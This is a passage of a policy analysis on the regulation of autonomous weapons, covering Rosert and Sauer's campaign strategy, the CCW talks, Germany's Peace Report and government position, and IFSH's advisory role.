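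These answers are weak evidence of support for a policy. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz defended his own experiments, stressing that public opposition depends on context and that support rises when the weapons seem more necessary. He distinguished this kind of research from measuring attitudes "in a vacuum". A scenario also supplies facts that voters would not have in a real war, such as a trustworthy estimate of the risk of error. Someone who approves of an autonomous weapon in one imagined battle may still want a treaty against such weapons, if only because the enemy would have them too.

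### Rosert and Sauer's alternative strategy

Rosert and Sauer's *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020) compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with earlier disarmament campaigns. Rosert's contact details on the article include both IFSH and the University of Hamburg, while Sauer worked at the Bundeswehr University in Munich. They thought the campaigners were following an old pattern too closely. The campaigners argued that the weapons were indiscriminate, demanded a ban, and were increasingly prepared to leave the CCW for another forum, as opponents of landmines had done in the 1990s.

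They argue that autonomy has special characteristics that call for a different approach. They recommend that campaigners base their case on human dignity, ask for a positive duty of human control, and challenge the CCW's consensus principle instead of taking the process elsewhere.

#### Human dignity

Opponents of anti-personnel mines based much of their case on the fact that mines cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. This argument is riskier against autonomous weapons, which run on software. Rosert and Sauer pointed out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that the argument makes these weapons acceptable as soon as people believe they can make the distinction, so better sensors could defeat the campaign against them.

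The usual argument from dignity is that nobody should die because a sensor reading matched a stored profile, without a human having judged that this particular killing was justified. The argument applies however accurate the weapon is, because a machine does not understand what a life is and so treats the victim as an object.

One objection is that war already causes many such deaths, since a gunner who shells a map reference does not consider the victims one by one either. A defender of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner at least decides to attack that place at that moment, and that a court can hold the gunner responsible. I find the objection about lives harder to answer.

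If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers would, a rule that kept humans in charge would lead to more civilian deaths, and anyone who defends the rule solely on grounds of dignity has to accept those deaths.

The dignity argument also applies to fewer weapons than the campaign wants it to. It counts against machines that attack people, but much less clearly against those that attack missiles or unmanned vehicles. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post by the International Committee of the Red Cross on its blog, makes a similarly narrow demand for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

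The survey evidence suggests that dignity is a weak argument for winning over the public, which is awkward for Rosert and Sauer. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested several familiar arguments on Americans. The danger of accidents had the strongest association with their attitudes, and there was only limited evidence that concern about dignity increased opposition. In *Mind over Metal*, information about risk also made a difference in all four countries.

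That does not settle the matter. People who already find killing by machine degrading will not change their answer because they read about it in a questionnaire. More importantly, Rosert and Sauer were worried about what happens when the machines improve, which is when a public that objects mainly to errors would be most likely to drop its objection. Campaigners could reasonably talk about accidents to get attention and still base the legal rule on dignity, so that it still applies when the technology improves.

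#### A duty of human control

A ban must describe what it forbids. That is fairly easy for landmines, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons, sometimes with a software update. A duty of human control avoids part of this problem because it applies to the use of force, whatever the weapon. The long dispute over lethality supports Rosert and Sauer on this point.

However, states can argue about how much control the duty requires for as long as they argued about what an autonomous weapon is, and the rolling text shows them doing so. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer acknowledged that such an obligation requires new diplomatic language and that states find the military value of autonomy hard to give up while arms control is in decline, but he still considered regulation imperative.

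A case from Ukraine shows how much depends on the wording. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that after a launch "we know everything will be dead" inside the chosen area. A person chose the area and launched the swarm, and software identified the targets. Some governments could call that human control, while others would say the duty should rule it out.

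León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the institute, is more concerned with what happens when human control is missing. He argues that current proposals leave a gap in enforcement, which may make it impossible to hold anyone accountable.

The final night in November suggests that proposing a positive duty instead of a ban would not have been enough to get Russia to agree to negotiations. Russia reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", which a duty might have avoided. But it also rejected the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind.

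#### The consensus rule

One advantage of staying in the CCW, as Rosert and Sauer advise, is that Russia, the United States and China all belong to it. But SIPRI has described pressure from various sides to move the debate elsewhere, and Human Rights Watch had called for an alternative forum by 2022. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* cites the landmine precedent as a warning that requiring unanimity in the CCW can limit how far regulation goes. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* argues that failure in the CCW is useful because it can rally other governments and stigmatise those that used their veto.

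The consensus rule is hard to contest from inside the conference, because a state that can hold up the agenda, as Russia did on the first day in November, can presumably also hold up a change in how the conference takes decisions. A determined chair could declare that consensus does not mean unanimity, as the Mexican chair of the UN climate talks in Cancún did in 2010 over Bolivia's objection. Overruling Russia and the United States on weapons would be harder, and the majority in Geneva made concessions instead.

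Even a successful challenge might gain less than it seems to. Russia would not have to join a protocol adopted over its objection, so the protocol could end up with much the same members as a treaty made elsewhere. The veto only stops other states from making rules for themselves under the CCW, and they can make the same rules in another forum without Russia's permission.

Such a treaty would have to influence states that did not join it through stigma, as supporters of the landmine ban hoped theirs would. The landmine ban is a less encouraging precedent than it was in 2020. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

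## Reports and advice for German and European policymakers

IFSH gives its advice mainly through the Peace Report, which it publishes with three other institutes, and through its Berlin office. Anyone who advises the German government to accept limits on autonomous weapons now faces the argument that defence against Russia should come first. The states that left the landmine treaty put that defence ahead of a ban they had once supported.

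### How the Peace Report is made

The Peace Report (*Friedensgutachten*) has appeared every year since 1987. IFSH now produces it with the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), the Bonn International Centre for Conflict Studies (bicc) and the Institute for Development and Peace (INEF) at the University of Duisburg-Essen. Each institute supplies one editor. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *Peace report warns of the erosion of the world order* (2026), Ursula Schröder was IFSH's editor that year.

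The institutes present the report each June at the federal press conference in Berlin. They then discuss it in the Chancellery, in ministries, with parliamentary groups and, according to INEF, in Bundestag committees.

Specialists write the chapters of the Friedensgutachten, and a smaller group writes a joint statement with recommendations for the German government. The 2026 statement, *Die neuen Warlords. Gewaltdynamiken einhegen* ("The New Warlords: Containing the Dynamics of Violence"), has ten recommendations, most of them on international law, the United Nations and development aid. The two on technology are that Europe should depend less on the United States and China for AI, and that Germany should help create more flexible arms control that covers new weapons and digital systems. Schröder wrote the statement with five others, so IFSH's leadership supports both.

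The statement accuses the government of losing credibility by tolerating American and Israeli breaches of international law. The newspaper taz reported the criticism in *Friedensforscher kritisieren Regierung* (Güler, 2026), under a headline that called the government too timid towards warlords.

### Autonomous weapons in the 2026 edition

Eleven researchers wrote the Friedensgutachten's technology chapter, *Risiken und Chancen neuer Technologien* ("Risks and Opportunities of New Technologies", 2026). Eight work at PRIF and three at IFSH: Timur Kadyshev, Mateusz Łabuz and Matthias Schulze. They did not sign individual passages, but Kadyshev works on missile defence, Łabuz on deepfakes and Schulze on cybersecurity, so PRIF researchers more likely wrote the passages on autonomous weapons. Anja Dahlmann and Ondřej Rosendorf, who publish on autonomous weapons at IFSH, are not among the eleven.

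The eleven describe weapons that people still mostly control. Autonomy so far covers mainly navigation, route planning and swarm coordination. AI increasingly helps to find targets, for example by recognising camouflage nets and alerting the operator, but a person usually decides whether to attack. It has been technically possible for years to let the machine decide. Jamming creates pressure to do so. Some operators in Ukraine avoid jamming by steering drones through fibre-optic cables, which reduces range and flexibility. Manufacturers are working on drones that can finish an attack on their own, and the German company Helsing advertises its HX-2 as able to strike without a continuous data link.

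The researchers infer from this limited use that the international debate since 2014 has had an effect. The evidence for that is thin. Armed forces may also have limited their use because autonomous targeting was unreliable or commanders feared for their own troops. Stronger evidence would be a government declining, on legal or moral grounds, to use a weapon that worked well, but the chapter contains no such case.

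They also expect the restraint to weaken. Their example is the dispute between Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, and the AI company Anthropic, which had sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. They conclude that objections from scientists, politicians or companies have only a limited effect on governments pursuing power.

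IFSH researchers write that a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons "remains unrealistic" in 2026 because states disagree over definitions and the technological leaders use their vetoes. The November conference in Geneva left open whether a future instrument will be binding, which is consistent with their assessment. They see more movement outside the UN, at the conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In 2024, 61 states supported a REAIM plan that calls for human control and reliable systems. A commission linked to the conferences later added "responsibility by design", which means that developers build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start. None of this is legally binding, and the researchers leave open whether it would last if some states ignored it.

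The chapter's eight recommendations deal with missiles, chemical and biological weapons, nuclear fuel, research security, European AI and the use of AI in verification. None is about autonomous weapons, even though the review conference was five months away and Germany had a seat and a position there. A belief that a ban was out of reach explains why the researchers did not ask for one, but not why they left out smaller measures, such as limits on the area and duration of an attack.

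The recommendation on European AI also fits awkwardly with the analysis before it. The researchers say AI intensifies rivalry between great powers, then advise Europe to build up its own computing capacity, supply chains and expertise. They argue that dependence gives Washington and Beijing leverage over European governments and over companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-production machines. That is a good reason, but the same capacity could serve European weapons programmes, and the researchers set no condition on that use.

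### The government's position

The federal government reports to parliament every year on arms control. *Rüstungskontrolle, Abrüstung, Nichtverbreitung 2025*, written before late April 2026, puts strengthening deterrence and defence first. Arms control is "complementary" to that effort and continues where it is still possible.

Germany, together with France and a group of eleven states, supports a two-tier approach to autonomous weapons. It would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. The peace researchers, by contrast, call a ban unrealistic.

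The government was describing a negotiating aim and the researchers were making a forecast, so they disagree less than it seems. The proposed ban might cover very few weapons. A government that counts the swarm attack near Bakhmut as under human control could place even that in the second tier. The proposal's effect would then depend almost entirely on the rules for the second tier, which the government's report does not spell out.

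The government and the researchers agree on much of the rest. The government takes part in REAIM, co-sponsored a UN resolution on military AI in 2025 and wants to use AI for verification. Both complain about Russian obstruction. The government reports that in 2025 Russia again kept substantive results of the CCW meetings out of the formal record and largely blocked exchanges with civil organisations.

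The government and the Peace Report differ more over the United States and missiles. The government welcomes America's offers to hold talks with Russia and China, and regards direct talks among the three as a precondition for progress in nuclear and conventional arms control. The Peace Report calls on Germany to name American violations of international law and to seek limits on missiles in Europe itself.

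### Deterrence and arms control

Max Mutschler sets out the argument for rearmament in *Abschreckung vs. Rüstungskontrolle?* (Wissenschaft & Frieden, 2026). Supporters of rearmament believe that Russia's ambitions extend beyond Ukraine. They think that after a success there, Russia might seize part of the Baltic states to split NATO, and that large gaps in European forces could tempt it to try. A government that accepts this argument will be reluctant to give up any useful weapon before Russia does.

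The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* ("More AI for Defence and Resilience") applies similar reasoning to AI. The foundation, which is close to the Christian Democrats, warns that hybrid war is already under way. It wants clear responsibilities and a basic trust in Germany's own AI systems, so that caution does not paralyse decisions and innovation. According to a more guarded contribution to another of the foundation's publications, the Bundeswehr should continue to use autonomy in Patriot air defence and on its frigates, but the unregulated spread of autonomy could leave nobody responsible for unlawful attacks.

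Three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the 2025 Friedensgutachten, *Frieden retten!* ("Save Peace!"), made closing the gaps in European defence its first recommendation. Its third was to accompany the build-up with arms control and diplomacy to avoid a spiral of escalation. The peace researchers therefore argue that rearmament without arms control is dangerous, not that Germany should disarm, and they make that argument mostly about missiles.

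In the 2026 edition, they argue that offensive missiles are improving faster than defences. Europe is too large to shield, and interceptors run out faster than factories replace them. They think a moratorium on land-based missiles of the range once banned by the INF Treaty, with mutual transparency, could reduce the danger more than any expansion of missile defence. However, they also report that Russia has expanded its land-based missile forces since the treaty ended. A halt to new deployments would leave those missiles in place, so Germany would need to give its allies a reason to accept the imbalance.

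Sceptics of rearmament argue that an attack on NATO would be too damaging for Russia, that the war in Ukraine has favoured the defender, and that European NATO members are stronger than Russia even without the United States. Mutschler finds neither the sceptics nor the supporters of rearmament fully convincing. As a middle way he recommends "deterrence by denial", which means making an attack look hopeless instead of threatening massive retaliation. His model is the Baltic Defence Line, a belt of bunkers and trenches several kilometres deep, with preparations for tank barriers and minefields. He would spend less on expensive projects such as F-35 fighters and seek limits on long-range missiles.

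Mutschler's plan also requires more short- and medium-range armed drones, which militaries have reason to make more autonomous because of jamming. Even with a defensive strategy, Germany would therefore still have to decide how much human control to require. That decision might be easier, because a force defending a prepared line against tanks can accept tighter limits on where its drones fly and what they attack than a force searching a city for individual fighters.

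### The CNTR Monitor

The Foreign Office funds a second group that advises on military technology, the Cluster for Natural and Technical Science Arms Control Research (CNTR). CNTR is based at PRIF and works with the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Giessen, according to the CNTR Monitor's *Editorial* (2024). Its political scientists work with physicists, biologists, chemists, engineers and computer scientists. The Monitor is CNTR's annual report. Malte Göttsche and Christopher Daase of PRIF edited the first issue, which appeared in November 2024.

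The Monitor should not count as IFSH work, because IFSH is not a named partner and the two outside reviewers whom the editors thank, Jürgen Altmann and Kathryn Nixdorff, are not on the IFSH staff. The Monitor's researchers and those of IFSH do know each other well, and Göttsche and Daase wrote the 2026 technology chapter of the Peace Report with the three IFSH researchers.

A more formal link is CBWNet, a research network on the norms against chemical and biological weapons. The federal research ministry agreed to fund it for four years from April 2022. Alexander Kelle leads the IFSH team, and the partners include PRIF, the University of Giessen and a research centre at the University of Hamburg. Nixdorff also belongs to the network. The network's recent work covers chemical terrorism, disputes over the chemical weapons ban and how to verify the biological weapons treaty. IFSH therefore cooperates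 with two of CNTR's three institutions, but on a different subject.

In 2020, Hendrik Erz at IFSH raised the problem that software has no fixed location for inspectors to visit. The CNTR Monitor's *Artificial Intelligence, Semiconductors, and the Military* (2024) offers an answer, which is that governments could try to control the hardware. Powerful AI needs large numbers of specialised chips. A data centre with tens of thousands of them can draw 100 megawatts or more, and a few companies, above all in Taiwan, make the most advanced ones. The chapter cites as a model a 2023 American executive order that used the computing power needed to train a system as a measurable threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but governments can use such a threshold without it.

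However, hardware limits would do little about small autonomous weapons. The chapter also reports that ordinary smartphone chips can now recognise images, and that manufacturers can cheaply give large numbers of small drones this ability. A limit on data centres might slow the training of the largest models, but a drone that picks out vehicles needs too little computing power to be affected. The 2026 Peace Report was more pessimistic, saying that states would have to control abstract functions instead of products and that this was hardly feasible.

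The chapter is stronger on human control. Israel used the Lavender and Gospel systems in Gaza to mark people and objects as possible targets, and an officer could still make the final decision. But by then the software had already selected and weighed the data in countless small steps that the officer could not see. Methods for explaining an AI system's output tend to make the system slower and less capable. Armed forces value speed, so the chapter's conclusion that these methods will barely spread without binding legal requirements is plausible. This is also a reason to doubt that the voluntary REAIM commitments will be enough.

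### Briefings, the lobby register and parliament

The Berlin office gives IFSH direct access to politicians. After the 2025 federal election, it held short breakfast briefings for new members of parliament, their staff and ministry officials. IFSH lists the topics as the future of the nuclear order, conventional defence in the Baltic region and active cyber defence. Closed briefings covered missile defence and "nuclear responsibility", and in June officials from the defence ministry came to discuss NATO's regional defence plans. At the end of the year, Thomas Röwekamp, chair of the Bundestag's defence committee, was patron of a parliamentary evening at which Ulrich Kühn spoke. None of these events was about autonomous weapons.

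IFSH's entry in the German Bundestag's lobby register shows a small advocacy operation. In 2025 the institute spent between €140,001 and €150,000 on advocacy, equal to about 3% of the public grants listed in the entry. The work took up 1.5 full-time posts and was done by Kühn, Dahlmann and Schröder. The entry lists eleven policy fields, including cybersecurity and defence but not AI. It names no specific bill or regulation that the institute wants to change, so outsiders have no draft law to compare with IFSH's advice.

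Schröder served as an outside expert on the Bundestag's commission of inquiry into Germany's engagement in Afghanistan, which published its final report in January 2025. This was the most formal role in parliament that IFSH reports for that year, and it was unrelated to AI. Carsten Wode, the managing director, says colleagues in Berlin also advise parliamentary groups and provide information to committees, but he does not mention a hearing on AI.

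The German parliament has sought advice on autonomous weapons from its own technology assessment office (TAB). TAB's *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), which summarises the office's study for the research committee, explains that all technologically advanced countries pursue autonomy because it saves the time that data transmission and human reactions take. It is unconfirmed whether IFSH contributed to the study. Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) wrote an earlier study of autonomous weapons at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, a think tank that advises the government and parliament, rather than at IFSH.

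IFSH's international advice in 2025 was also mainly about subjects other than military AI. New Zealand's foreign ministry paid Moritz Kütt to work on how the treaty banning nuclear weapons should define a nuclear weapons programme. The series *OSCE Insights* contains recommendations for the OSCE. The work closest to military AI was Łabuz's interpretation of the rules on deepfakes in the EU's AI Act, which exempts systems used only for military purposes.

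### Following one recommendation

A meeting with a minister's staff is evidence of access, but advice has influence only if officials would otherwise have decided differently. The order of events can at least rule out some claims of influence. The Peace Report's recommendation on AI in verification is a useful case because several dated documents mention the idea.

In May 2025 the Foreign Office took part in a CNTR workshop in Frankfurt on new technologies, which also covered their use in verification. That November, PRIF (2025) announced a new issue of the Monitor on AI, whose topics included checking ceasefires. The government then endorsed the use of AI for verification in its arms control report. In June 2026 the Peace Report recommended that Germany hold a workshop on the possibilities and problems of such tools, so that other states come to accept them. The researchers pointed out that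 the International Atomic Energy Agency already runs more than 1,300 surveillance cameras, and that AI could help analyse the images.

The government had already adopted the general idea when the Peace Report recommended the workshop. CNTR may have helped to persuade officials in 2025, or they may have gone to Frankfurt because they were already interested. The documented contact on this question took place in Frankfurt, and IFSH's known contribution is the later chapter, which three of its researchers co-wrote. The workshop proposal was new, and the government's next arms control report should show whether Germany held one.
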